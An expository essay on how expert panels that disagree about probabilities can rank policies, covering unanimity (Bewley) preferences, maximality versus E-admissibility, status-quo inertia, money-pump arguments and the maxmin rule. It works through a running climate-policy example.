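# Unanimity Rules for Expert Panels Choosing Between Policies

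## Experts, policies and expected utility

Governments often ask a panel of experts to help them choose between policies whose results nobody can foresee. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, give two examples: climate scientists advising the European Union on carbon emissions, and epidemiologists advising a prime minister at the start of the coronavirus outbreak. Data were scarce in early March 2020, so one epidemiologist could think several hundred thousand infections across Europe quite likely while another doubted it. Such a panel needs a way to turn several opinions into one recommendation.

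Under the unanimity rule, the panel prefers one policy to another if every expert gives the first the higher expected utility, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. The rule belongs partly to decision theory, which studies how a person should choose under uncertainty, and partly to social choice theory, which studies how a group should combine its members' preferences. Both fields use much the same small set of concepts.

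### States, outcomes and policies

The framework comes largely from *The Foundations of Statistics*, which the American statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 and later revised (Savage 1972). The book starts from a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The two *states* are that the sixth egg is good and that it is rotten. A state describes whatever the decision-maker is uncertain about, in enough detail to settle everything relevant to the choice. An *outcome* is anything that may happen to the decision-maker as a result, such as a six-egg omelet, or no omelet and five wasted eggs.

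In Savage's omelet example, a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl can break a sixth into the same bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Savage calls each option an act, but for a government *policy* is the more natural word. Formally, a policy f is a function that assigns an outcome f(s) to each state s. Breaking the egg into the bowl yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. Two policies with the same outcome in every state count as the same policy.

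People often don't know what a policy would do even when they know the other facts, and Savage includes this uncertainty in the states. If the cook isn't sure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, there are four states instead of two. Similarly, a government unsure how far a carbon tax would reduce emissions can make the response to the tax part of the state. Savage also treats a sequence of decisions as a single act chosen now, such as "break it into the bowl, and if that goes wrong have toast." He thought it absurd to plan a whole life this way. In practice, people limit themselves to a small world for the problem at hand, and he admitted that he had no general rule for choosing one.

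A small example shows how experts come to disagree. Suppose a government faces only two possible states, severe warming and mild warming, and can choose from three policies. *Cut* means reducing emissions sharply now, *Wait* means doing nothing yet, and *Hedge* is a moderate programme whose result is equally good in either state.

| Policy | Severe warming | Mild warming |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | 10 | 0 |
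| Wait | 0 | 10 |
| Hedge | 4 | 4 |

### Utilities, probabilities and the expected value

The numbers in the table are *utilities*, which measure how good each outcome is, not sums of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the usual way to measure them with an example about holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until they are indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Similarly, Hedge's 4 means that the government is indifferent between Hedge's outcome for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of the best outcome in the table and a 60% chance of the worst.

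The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Doubling every number in the table and adding 3 would turn 0, 4 and 10 into 3, 11 and 23 without changing any ranking by expected utility. Because each person's scale is arbitrary, one person's utilities are not automatically comparable with another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people can rank every option and every lottery identically even if one finds the options anywhere from wonderful to unbearable and the other finds them all mildly bad. Their choices would not reveal this difference. Adding up different people's utilities therefore requires a further assumption about how their scales line up.

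Each expert contributes a probability for each state. Write pᵢ(s) for the probability that expert i gives to state s, and u for the utility function. The expected utility of policy f for expert i is then

EUᵢ(f) = Σₛ pᵢ(s) · u(f(s)),

that is, the utility of the policy in each state, weighted by how likely the expert thinks that state is, and summed over the states.

Expert 1 gives severe warming a probability of 0.1 and mild warming 0.9. For this expert, the expected utility of Cut is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and that of Wait is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Hedge has an expected utility of 4 whatever the probabilities. Expert 2 gives severe warming a probability of 0.9, which swaps the expected utilities of Cut and Wait.

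| Policy | Expert 1 (severe: 0.1) | Expert 2 (severe: 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | 1 | 9 |
| Wait | 9 | 1 |
| Hedge | 4 | 4 |

Expert 1 ranks the policies Wait, Hedge, Cut, and Expert 2 ranks them in the opposite order. They agree about how good each outcome would be, so their rankings differ only because they assign different probabilities to severe warming. When experts share utilities, they differ only in their probabilities, so Bastianello and colleagues use "expert" and "probability distribution" as synonyms. The panel is then a set of distributions, called its *belief set*, which here has two members, one for each expert.

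### Why both experts may be reasonable

When experts' estimates are as far apart as 0.1 and 0.9, whether at least one of them must have made a mistake depends on what a probability is. Savage distinguished three families of answers to that question.

Objectivistic views, as he called them, hold that probabilities belong to repeatable processes such as coin tosses, and that only repetition gives evidence about them. The coming century of warming will happen once, so on a strict version of this view neither expert's number measures anything. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, raise the same worry about wars and financial crises in 2060, for which it is unclear whether objective probabilities exist. On "necessary" views, a probability is the degree to which the evidence logically supports a proposition. Two people who reason correctly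 from the same evidence should then reach the same number, so at least one of the two experts has reasoned incorrectly or lacks evidence that the other has.

Savage held a personalistic view, in which a probability measures how confident a particular person is, and two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ. He admitted that he had no strong argument that reasoning could never bring everyone to agreement, but he thought the burden of proof lay with those who believed it could.

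His main theorem gives the view more substance than that admission suggests. Savage proposed axioms for preferences between policies, for example that someone who prefers f to g and g to h should also prefer f to h. He proved that anyone who satisfies them acts as if maximising expected utility, with a probability distribution uniquely determined by their preferences. The axioms concern how one person's preferences fit together. They contain nothing about the climate and don't favour 0.1 over 0.9, so both experts can satisfy all of them.

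Shared evidence usually narrows such gaps, but it can take a great deal of evidence to do so. In one of Savage's examples, Peter is nearly certain that 55% of a large electorate voted for a measure and 45% against, while Paul is nearly certain of the reverse. Each gives the other one chance in ten billion of being right. They look at a random sample of 1,001 ballots. If Paul is right, there is only about an even chance that the sample will bring Peter, who interprets the ballots correctly but started far from the truth, to give the truth a probability as high as 0.05.

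Some experts' probabilities can still be better than others', since an expert can misread data or stick to a model that has failed before. Savage claims only that disagreement does not by itself prove that anyone on the panel has reasoned badly. A panel therefore cannot expect to remove all its disagreements by finding an expert who reasoned badly.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Experts 1 and 2 disagree about *probabilities only*. A well-known example from climate science concerns equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in global mean temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, plot twenty different probability distributions for it from the scientific literature. The distributions differ mostly because the research groups used different climate models, and partly because they used different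 data and statistical methods. Heal and Millner regard all the groups as intellectually respectable.

People can also disagree about *values only*. The economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern both estimated the social cost of carbon, the harm in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Nordhaus's work implied about $20 or less, and Stern's more than $200. Heal and Millner quote the economist Robert Pindyck, who attributes the gap to different assumptions about discounting, roughly how much less the welfare of future people should count. With Nordhaus's assumptions, Stern would also have found a low cost. In the small example, suppose both experts give severe warming a probability of 0.5, but one rates Hedge's outcome at 4 and the other at 7. Cut and Wait have an expected utility of 5 for both experts, so the first ranks Hedge last and the second ranks it first, and climate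 measurements can't settle which rating is right.

In many public disputes, people disagree about both what will happen and how much it would matter. An observer who sees only which policy each person prefers can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from each source.

There are good reasons to treat disagreements over probabilities and over values as separate problems. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, note that tastes cannot be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is mistaken. A panel split over probabilities can gather data, check track records or compare how well different models have done. None of this settles a split over values, which is about whose interests should count and by how much. Pivato and Tchouante call the first problem epistemic and the second ethical, and see no reason why a single theorem should solve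 both.

The mathematics also depends on whether the members differ in their probabilities, their utilities or both. When only probabilities differ, there is a single utility scale, and the panel still has to decide how to handle several distributions. When only utilities differ, a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 supports using a weighted sum of the members' utilities. When both differ, a difference in beliefs can offset a difference in values, so that members want the same policy for incompatible reasons. That can't happen in quite the same way when they share either their beliefs or their values.

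### Advising and deciding

A panel's job strongly affects which of these disagreements it faces. In *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement*, French, Hanea and colleagues (2021) distinguish two roles that are easy to confuse.

In the first, the panel advises an outside decision-maker, who answers for the consequences. The experts estimate scientific probabilities and quantities, and the decision-maker supplies the value judgements. In the warming example, the government would fill in the payoff table, and the experts would contribute only the 0.1 and the 0.9. If everyone keeps to their role, disagreement about values can't arise within the panel. The government can also treat the experts unequally. If it thinks one of them is habitually overconfident, it can adjust that expert's numbers or give them less weight.

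In the second role the panel decides, and its members are accountable for the result. They may have stakes of their own, or may act for people who do. On a regional council, for example, some members may speak for farmers and others for coastal towns, so each brings utilities as well as probabilities. French and colleagues argue that fairness then matters in a way it doesn't for advisers, and that each member should be able to vote on his or her own best beliefs, even if other members think those beliefs unreliable.

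Unanimity matters for a different reason in each role. If every adviser finds that f has a higher expected utility than g, the government learns that its choice between the two doesn't depend on which adviser is right. If everyone with a stake prefers f to g, choosing f over g overrides nobody. The first reason concerns evidence and the second is closer to consent, so an argument that works in one role may fail in the other.

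The roles don't perfectly match the kinds of disagreement. A jury makes a decision, yet Savage used it as his model of a group with common values, because jurors are supposed to take their values from the law and differ only about the facts. Some panels also have no particular decision to consider. French and colleagues cite the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, as an example of expert judgement collected for other people to use in circumstances not yet defined. Nobody can apply the unanimity rule to such a report until someone adds a list of policies and a set of utilities.

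### The Pareto condition

Whatever its role, a panel that wants to speak as one body needs a ranking of its own, and that ranking should have something to do with what its members think. The *Pareto condition* is the usual minimum: if every member prefers policy f to policy g, the group must prefer f to g too. In symbols, number the members 1 to n, let 0 stand for the group, and write f ≻ᵢ g for "i prefers f to g". Then for any two policies f and g,

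if f ≻ᵢ g for every i = 1, …, n, then f ≻₀ g.

In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) uses a close variant that replaces "prefers" with "at least as good as", and describes the principle as widely accepted in economics and social choice theory.

The condition restricts the group's ranking only where its members agree. Experts 1 and 2 disagree about every pair among Cut, Wait and Hedge, so any ranking of those three policies would satisfy it. If a fourth policy yields 3 in both states, both experts put it below Hedge, and a panel that ranked it above Hedge would violate the condition. The unanimity rule ranks one policy above another only when all members do. A group that averages its members' opinions or takes a vote also ranks policies they disagree about, and may or may not respect their agreements.

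The unanimity condition seems hard to reject when everyone knows what each policy will bring about. Uncertainty complicates it, because a preference between policies then depends on both beliefs and values. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, find the condition more convincing when the members share either beliefs or values. Members of an advisory panel share values if they all work with the government's utilities. If the members of a council differ in both beliefs and values, even their unanimous preference needs further scrutiny.

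## The unanimity test and what it leaves undecided

When panel members share the government's utilities and disagree only about probabilities, the unanimity rule matches a well-known model in decision theory. The economist Truman Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), dropped from Savage's theory the axiom of *completeness*, which requires a person to be able to compare any two options. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, give the usual definition of the preferences that result. For a belief set P,

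f ≿ g if and only if EUₚ(f) ≥ EUₚ(g) for every p in P,

where f ≿ g means "f is at least as good as g". Economists call this a *Bewley preference*. They usually have in mind one person who finds several distributions plausible, but the definition fits a panel equally well. It differs slightly from the unanimity rule when an expert finds two policies exactly equal. If every other expert prefers f, then f ranks above g on Bewley's definition but not under the unanimity rule.

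### Why it is enough to ask the experts

Suppose engineers propose a policy called Protect, a programme of sea walls with a utility of 9 if warming is severe and 3.5 if it is mild. Expert 1 gives severe warming a probability of 0.1, and Expert 2 gives it 0.9. Protect's expected utility is therefore 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.05 for Expert 1 and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 8.45 for Expert 2. Both prefer it to Hedge, which scores 4, even though Protect does worse than Hedge if warming is mild.

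A minister might worry that somebody with a more moderate view, say 0.5, would disagree. That can't happen, because expected utility is linear in probabilities. If q is a weighted average of the two experts' distributions, with weight w on Expert 1, then

EU_q(f) − EU_q(g) = w[EU₁(f) − EU₁(g)] + (1 − w)[EU₂(f) − EU₂(g)].

If both brackets are positive, the total is positive too. At 0.5, for example, Protect scores 6.25 and Hedge scores 4. The same argument works for any number of experts, so a panel of n members needs only n comparisons to cover every weighted average of their opinions.

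Adding all those averages to the belief set therefore leaves the ranking unchanged, and theorists normally add them. According to Danan and colleagues, the ranking of all possible policies uniquely determines the enlarged set. Someone who knew the whole ranking could work out that the panel's probabilities run from 0.1 to 0.9, but couldn't tell whether the panel had two members or twenty.

### What the rule keeps and what it gives up

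A Bewley preference has every property of ordinary expected-utility preferences except completeness. It is *transitive*, so if every expert ranks f at least as high as g, and g at least as high as h, then every expert ranks f at least as high as h. It satisfies *independence*, so mixing two policies with a third at the same odds doesn't change their order. For example, a panel that prefers Protect to Hedge also prefers a lottery between Protect and Wait to a lottery at the same odds between Hedge and Wait. It also respects *dominance*, so a policy whose outcome is at least as good in every state ranks at least as high, whatever the experts believe. The panel's preference has these three properties because each expert's preference has them and the panel ranks one policy at least as high as another only when every expert does.

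Completeness fails, since the experts disagree about every pair among Cut, Wait and Hedge.

A panel could restore completeness by calling f at least as good as g whenever *at least one* expert does. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, compare this "for some" rule with Bewley's "for all" rule. The "for some" rule ranks every pair, because each expert does, but it isn't transitive. Let Trim be a worse version of Hedge, worth 3 in either state. Expert 1 rates Trim above Cut (3 against 1), and Expert 2 rates Cut above Hedge (9 against 4). On the "for some" rule, Trim is then at least as good as Cut, and Cut is at least as good as Hedge, but Trim is not at least as good as Hedge, because no expert thinks it is.

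### Every expert has a veto

Every member has a veto, as Bastianello and colleagues point out, because one dissenter breaks unanimity. Suppose a third expert joins and gives severe warming a probability of 0.05. For this expert, Protect has an expected utility of 3.775, below Hedge's 4, so the panel no longer ranks the two. A new member can remove rankings but never add one, because any ranking still requires all the existing members to agree.

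Some members' vetoes never change the result. If the third expert had said 0.3, the ranking would have stayed the same, because 0.3 is a weighted average of 0.1 and 0.9. With two states, only the members with the lowest and highest probabilities affect the result, so a hundred-member panel could have ninety-eight members whose opinions make no difference.

The unanimity test gives a lot of influence to whoever chooses the panel. If one member is certain of severe warming and another is certain of mild warming, the panel can rank two policies only when one is at least as good as the other in both cases, and that comparison doesn't require experts. When the panel can't rank two policies, it is also hard to tell whether specialists are deeply split or one member has an extreme view.

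Bastianello and colleagues accept that a cautious rule will leave some policies unranked. A government could avoid this by relying on a single expert, but they see no objective way to find the best one. I think this is a fair objection to choosing one expert. It is less convincing as an objection to removing a panel member whose forecasts have repeatedly failed.

### Unbeaten, or best for somebody

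An incomplete ranking often has no best policy. Decision theorists have proposed two main tests of which policies are still acceptable, and the tests differ on whether Hedge passes.

*Maximality* accepts any policy that no available rival beats unanimously. Cut, Wait and Hedge all pass this test. The survey *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) traces the idea to work by Robert Aumann in 1962 and names the statistician Peter Walley as its champion. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a stricter test, *E-admissibility*, which accepts a policy only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the belief set. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that under maximality the distribution that favours a policy may change with the rival, while under E-admissibility a single distribution must favour it against all rivals.

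Hedge passes the maximality test because it beats Cut when the probability of severe warming is 0.1 and beats Wait when it is 0.9. It fails Levi's test because no probability makes it better than both. If p is the probability of severe warming, Cut scores 10p and Wait scores 10(1 − p). These scores add up to 10, so one of them is always at least 5, while Hedge always scores 4.

The case against Hedge looks stronger still if the government is willing to toss a coin between Cut and Wait. The coin toss has an expected utility of 5 for Expert 1 (half of 1 plus half of 9) and also for Expert 2, so both experts prefer it to Hedge.

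Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives a similar example with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 2.35 whatever happens. None of the other five beats it across the whole range, so it is maximal. A second bet pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Choosing the second with probability 20% and the third with probability 80% gives an expected 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, slightly more than the safe bet. Troffaes concludes that perhaps nobody should regard the safe bet as optimal. No lottery can beat an E-admissible option in this way, because the option is best under some distribution, and no lottery over its rivals does better under that distribution.

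The two tests always agree when there are only two options or when every lottery over the options is available. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that such lotteries are available. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, replied that they usually are not, and that if they always were, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. Levi's view seems to fit governments better, since it is hard to imagine one publicly choosing its climate policy by lottery.

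But Levi's test excludes the middle option even when no lottery is on offer. His main argument is about the size of the gains and losses. He compares a safe option worth nothing with two gambles. The first gamble gains $55 in one state and loses $45 in the other, and the second reverses the states. At even odds each gamble is worth $5, and at any other odds one of them is worth more, so the safe option is never best. Then he changes the gain to $45 and the loss to $55. At even odds both gambles now lose $5 on average, and the safe option is best. Maximality allows all three options in both versions. Levi objects that anyone who uses it considers only which of two options is better and ignores by how much.

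The same thing happens if Hedge is worth 6 instead of 4. It is then the best policy whenever the probability of severe warming is between 0.4 and 0.6, but neither expert's probability is in that range. Expert 1 still favours Wait and Expert 2 still favours Cut, each with an expected utility of 9. Whether Hedge is E-admissible therefore depends on whether the belief set includes averages of the experts' opinions, although these made no difference to the unanimity ranking. Levi includes them. That seems right in this case, because the two experts' expected utilities from any lottery between Cut and Wait add up to 10, so no such lottery would give both of them more than 6.

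E-admissibility can also reject a policy that it accepts against each alternative separately, and a government that consults a panel on one pair of policies at a time would not discover this. With Hedge at its original 4, it is acceptable when the only alternative is Cut or when the only alternative is Wait, but unacceptable when both are available. Levi doesn't consider this a defect, because he thinks the options are not comparable. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock 2020) gives, for each of the two tests, a set of axioms that no other rule satisfies, so neither test is merely an ad hoc repair of expected utility.

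Maximality seems to suit a panel that advises by unanimity better than Levi's test does. Both experts think Hedge isn't the best policy, but they disagree about what should replace it. If the government rejects Hedge and doesn't use a lottery, it has to choose Cut or Wait, and one expert will value the result at 1. Levi's test is still useful because it can show that a compromise policy may not be anyone's first choice at any plausible probability, and that it may be worth looking for a better compromise.

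### When "unranked" is read as "permitted"

Both tests tell the government which policies are acceptable in a single choice. Trouble can start when it chooses more than once.

Say the government has adopted Hedge. A minister proposes Cut, and the panel doesn't rank Cut below Hedge, so the government treats the change as permitted and makes it. Later another minister proposes Trim. Expert 1 prefers Trim to Cut, so the panel doesn't rank Trim below Cut, and the government switches again. It has gone from a policy worth 4 in every state to one worth 3 in every state, which both experts think is worse.

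| Step | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start with Hedge | 4 | 4 |
| Move to Cut | 1 | 9 |
| Move to Trim | 3 | 3 |

The essay *There are no coherence theorems*, on whether advanced AI systems must maximise expected utility, discusses this kind of sequence and credits it to the philosopher Ruth Chang. It also explains why the sequence wouldn't work if "unranked" meant "equally good". Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. The essay calls the second attitude a *preferential gap*. The panel has such a gap between Hedge and Cut and another between Hedge and Trim, which is how the sequence can end in a unanimous loss.

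### Keeping the status quo

Bewley added an *inertia* assumption to his theory, under which decision-makers accept an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, presents this as a way to prevent inconsistent series of decisions. If Hedge is the status quo, the government rejects Cut because Expert 1 objects, so it never moves on to Trim. If each change needs unanimous support, transitivity guarantees that every expert prefers the final policy to the original one.

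The drawback is that the outcome depends mostly on which policy is already in force. If Cut is in force, Expert 2 blocks any move to Wait or Hedge. If Wait is in force, Expert 1 blocks any move away from it. Hedge is also stable, since each expert objects to the other's favourite. All three policies are therefore stable, including the one that an expert rates at 1 when another is available at 9. Mu (2021), in *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, studies a person who goes through a list in order and keeps the current option whenever the next one is not comparable with it. If the list contains only Cut, Wait and Hedge, the person chooses whichever comes first.

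The status quo itself may be unclear. In climate policy it could be the current law, the current path of emissions, or the targets a government has already announced. The unanimity rule can't determine which of these to use. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, use a more general requirement, that the chosen option be at least as good as some reference option, such as the status quo. Somebody still has to pick the reference option, and people who disagree about policy will probably disagree about that too.

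Following inertia can also mean missing a sure gain. Walley worried that a cautious person offered each of Levi's original gambles separately could turn down both for the safe option and end up with nothing, although together the gambles would have paid $55 − $45 = $10 in either state. A government that follows inertia would miss the same gain if it asked its experts about each gamble separately. Levi answers that anyone who expects both decisions should consider them together, and that anyone who doesn't expect the second has nothing to reproach themselves for. This is a reason for governments to ask panels about packages of measures instead of one measure at a time.

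Packages don't solve every case, because sometimes the government can reach an improvement only by first adopting an unranked policy. Suppose Trim is in force, and the law requires the government to adopt Cut before it can adopt Hedge. Both experts prefer Hedge to Trim. But Expert 1 blocks the move to Cut if the panel considers it alone, and Expert 2 blocks the move to Hedge once Cut is the status quo. To reach Hedge, the government needs to approve both steps in advance and then stick to the plan.

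Inertia does have one advantage for anyone judging past decisions. Behavioural economists often explain people's attachment to what they already have by saying that their preferences change with their possessions. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this makes it impossible to tell whether a decision left someone better or worse off, and proposes incomplete but unchanging preferences instead. On that reading, a panel that refuses to move from Hedge to Cut, and would also refuse to move from Cut to Hedge, has the same preferences in both cases.

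### Remembering what the panel turned down

*There are no coherence theorems* proposes a less restrictive remedy: never choose an option that ranks below one already turned down. The government may switch from Hedge to Cut. It can then stay with Cut but can't accept Trim, because both experts prefer Hedge to Trim.

According to the essay, this policy never forces anyone to act against their preferences, as long as their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the offers and their own later choices. In the example, the policy would cause difficulty only if the panel ranked Cut below Trim, because refusing Trim would then mean keeping something worse. But Cut would then also rank below Hedge, and a panel that foresaw both offers would have kept Hedge.

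The philosopher Johan Gustafsson takes the opposite view in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), where he argues that rationality requires complete preferences. In the simple sequence nothing forces the panel to make the losing moves, so he constructs a longer one that is meant to force them. Translated into the running example, the government starts with Hedge and knows that it will receive up to four offers, in this order:

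1. Trim, worth 3 in either state.
2. An even cheaper hedge, worth 2 in either state.
3. Cut.
4. A wasteful version of Cut, slightly worse in both states.

Accepting an offer ends the sequence, and refusing all four leaves the government with Hedge. Gustafsson reasons backwards from the last offer, using a principle of precaution under which the panel doesn't refuse an offer if refusing might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better. At the fourth offer, wasteful Cut and Hedge are unranked, so the panel might choose either. Refusing Cut at the third offer could therefore lead to wasteful Cut, which is worse, and couldn't lead to anything ranked above Cut, so the panel would accept Cut. This means that at the second offer the panel is choosing between the hedge worth 2 and Cut, which are also unranked, so it might choose either. Refusing Trim at the first offer could therefore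 lead to the hedge worth 2, which is worse, and couldn't lead to anything ranked above Trim. The panel accepts Trim, although it could have kept Hedge for free.

A panel that remembers which options it has refused also avoids this problem. It won't take wasteful Cut after refusing Cut, or the hedge worth 2 after refusing Trim, so refusing Trim is no longer dangerous. Gustafsson rules out this solution by assuming *decision-tree separability*, which is the assumption in dispute. It holds, roughly, that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen, and not on options that are already gone.

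There is a case for the memory policy. Suppose two governments with identical panels both have Cut and could switch to Trim. The policy forbids the switch to the government that used to have Hedge and allows it to the other, although both face the same future. For a single person, this may look like clinging to the past. It seems less strange for a public body, which keeps minutes and has to explain why it gave up a policy that all its advisers preferred to the one it ended up with. Gustafsson's conclusion is also about what rationality requires of an individual, whereas each expert on the panel already has complete preferences and the gaps appear only when those preferences are combined.

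### Completing the ranking

A government that wants neither inertia nor a record of rejected policies can fill the gaps with a further rule. Danan and colleagues prove that if the completed ranking is transitive, respects the unanimous comparisons and satisfies a mild continuity condition, it must score each policy somewhere between its lowest and its highest expected utility:

V(f) = α(f) · minₚ EUₚ(f) + (1 − α(f)) · maxₚ EUₚ(f).

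The number α(f) lies between 0 and 1, measures how cautiously the government treats policy f, and may vary between policies. Some choices of α would reverse unanimous preferences, so not every formula of this kind is acceptable.

If the government uses the same α for every policy in the running example, Cut and Wait each score 9 − 8α, because their expected utilities range from 1 to 9, while Hedge always scores 4. Hedge scores highest when α is greater than 5/8. At α = 1, only the lowest expected utility counts, so the formula becomes the worst-case rule.

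## Choosing by the worst case when experts disagree

Bastianello and colleagues make the worst-case rule the second step of a procedure for their climate scientists. The government follows the experts where they are unanimous. If they disagree, it chooses the policy with the higher minimum, where the minimum of f is

V(f) = minᵢ EUᵢ(f).

The second step alone would lead to the same choices. Suppose every expert prefers f to g, and take the expert who rates f lowest. That expert rates g lower still, so g has a lower minimum than f. The worst-case rule therefore never overturns a unanimous preference. Keeping the steps separate still helps a government explain its choices, because it can distinguish those that all its advisers support from those it made out of caution.

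In the running example, Cut has a minimum of 1 (from Expert 1), Wait has a minimum of 1 (from Expert 2), and Hedge has a minimum of 4, so the government picks Hedge. If Protect is also available, its minimum is 4.05 and the government picks it instead, as unanimity requires. When a third expert joins and gives severe warming a probability of 0.05, Protect's minimum falls to 3.775 and the government goes back to Hedge.

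Bastianello and colleagues connect the second step with the precautionary principle. The principle has no generally accepted definition, but they take it to mean judging each policy by the opinion of the expert who is most pessimistic about it. That expert can differ from policy to policy. Expert 1 is the most pessimistic about Cut and the most optimistic about Wait, so the government isn't following the same climate scientist on every policy.

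### The theorem behind the two steps

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives the main argument for completing unanimity in this way. Preferences that people can fully justify are often incomplete, yet people still have to decide. So the paper gives a decision-maker two rankings. A choice is *objectively rational* if she can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others can't convince her that it is wrong. Objective rationality requires something like a proof, which may draw on data, accepted science and principles such as transitivity. Subjective rationality only requires that her preferences, taken together, withstand criticism.

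For a panel, the natural reading is that the government can prove f to be at least as good as g when every expert's numbers support it. Write f ≿* g for this unanimous ranking, which is a Bewley preference, and f ≿ᴳ g for the government's final ranking. Two axioms connect them:

- *Consistency*: if f ≿* g, then f ≿ᴳ g.
- *Default to Certainty*: if x has the same outcome in every state, and f ≿* x does not hold, then x ≻ᴳ f.

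Consistency requires the government to respect whatever the panel agrees on. Default to Certainty requires it to prefer a sure outcome to an uncertain policy if even one expert rates the policy lower. The theorem assumes that the final ranking is complete, transitive and continuous (roughly, small changes in the odds of a lottery don't make its value jump). Under these assumptions, both axioms hold if and only if the government uses the worst-case rule with the experts' belief set and the same utilities.

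If the government considers a sure outcome x exactly as good as f, then the utility of x must equal f's minimum. If x were worth more than the minimum, at least one expert would rate f below x, and by Default to Certainty the government would prefer x. If x were worth less, some better sure outcome y would have utility equal to the minimum. Every expert would rate f at least as high as y, so by Consistency the government would too. Since y is better than x, the government would then prefer f to x. Both cases contradict the assumption that the government considers x and f equally good.

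For example, the government must prefer a sure 1.5 to Cut, because Expert 1 values Cut at only 1. It must prefer Cut to a sure 0.9, because both experts value Cut at more than 0.9. The same reasoning applies to any sure outcome above or below 1, however close, so Cut is worth exactly 1 to the government.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule in 1989 from axioms about a single ranking. The belief set in their result describes a person's choices and need not match any outside evidence. A government could therefore satisfy the 1989 axioms while using a set of probabilities unrelated to its panel, a possibility that the 2010 theorem rules out.

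The worst-case rule does leave one awkward tie. A smaller version of Protect, worth 8.5 if warming is severe and 3.5 if it is mild, has an expected utility of 4 for Expert 1 and 8 for Expert 2. The rule scores both this policy and Hedge at 4, even though neither expert rates the smaller Protect below Hedge and one rates it far above. A sensible government would let Expert 2 break the tie.

### Is Default to Certainty reasonable?

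Gilboa and colleagues find Consistency more compelling than Default to Certainty. They consider Consistency essential because anyone who violates it rejects a preference that she could prove. They also discuss a slightly weaker version of Default to Certainty, called *Caution*, which lets the government treat the sure outcome and the doubtful policy as equally good. They call even this version "a much more demanding assumption" and accept that it leads to an extreme rule if the belief set represents hard evidence.

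The utilities already include how bad a catastrophe would be and any dislike of ordinary gambles, because lotteries with known odds determine the utility scale. The danger of catastrophe therefore doesn't justify Default to Certainty, which adds a further penalty for not knowing which expert is right. That penalty has some justification, because a government that chooses Cut may be choosing a policy worth 1, and it has no agreed odds for that outcome.

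The axiom ignores how much is at stake on each side of the disagreement. Suppose a policy is worth 3.9 to Expert 1 and 9 to Expert 2. The government must still prefer Hedge, which is worth 4, giving up a possible gain of 5 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1. Levi's complaint about maximality seems to apply here too.

The panel's agreement doesn't support caution over its opposite either. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) replaces Caution with a converse axiom called Abandon, which produces a "reckless" decision-maker who scores policies by their best case. On a panel, an uncertain policy would then beat a sure outcome if even one expert favoured it. Cut and Wait would each score 9, well above Hedge. This rule also respects every unanimous preference. So the theorem shows what a cautious government should do with a divided panel, but it assumes the caution rather than deriving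 it from the panel's agreement.

Default to Certainty favours predictable results, unlike Bewley's similar-looking inertia assumption, which favours the policy already in force. If Wait is the status quo, inertia keeps it, while the worst-case rule replaces it with Hedge. That seems an improvement, since doing nothing about the climate is not safe. Still, Default to Certainty is hard to accept as a general requirement of rationality. Gilboa and colleagues offer their axioms only as suggestions, and say that culture or personality may affect which ones people find convincing.

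### Hedge and the coin toss

If a coin toss between Cut and Wait isn't available, the worst-case rule picks Hedge, although both experts prefer the coin toss. If the coin toss is available, the rule picks it because its minimum is 5, so there is no conflict with unanimity.

The government rates Cut and Wait at 1 each, but a coin toss between them at 5. This violates independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good policies to be exactly as good as either. Gilboa and colleagues think a subjectively rational person can defend such preferences. Someone with no idea which of two states is more likely may, by symmetry, value a bet on either state equally and still prefer a mixture of the two bets, because mixing removes the uncertainty. The coin toss gives an even chance of 10 or 0 whether warming is severe or mild, so the disputed probability no longer matters.

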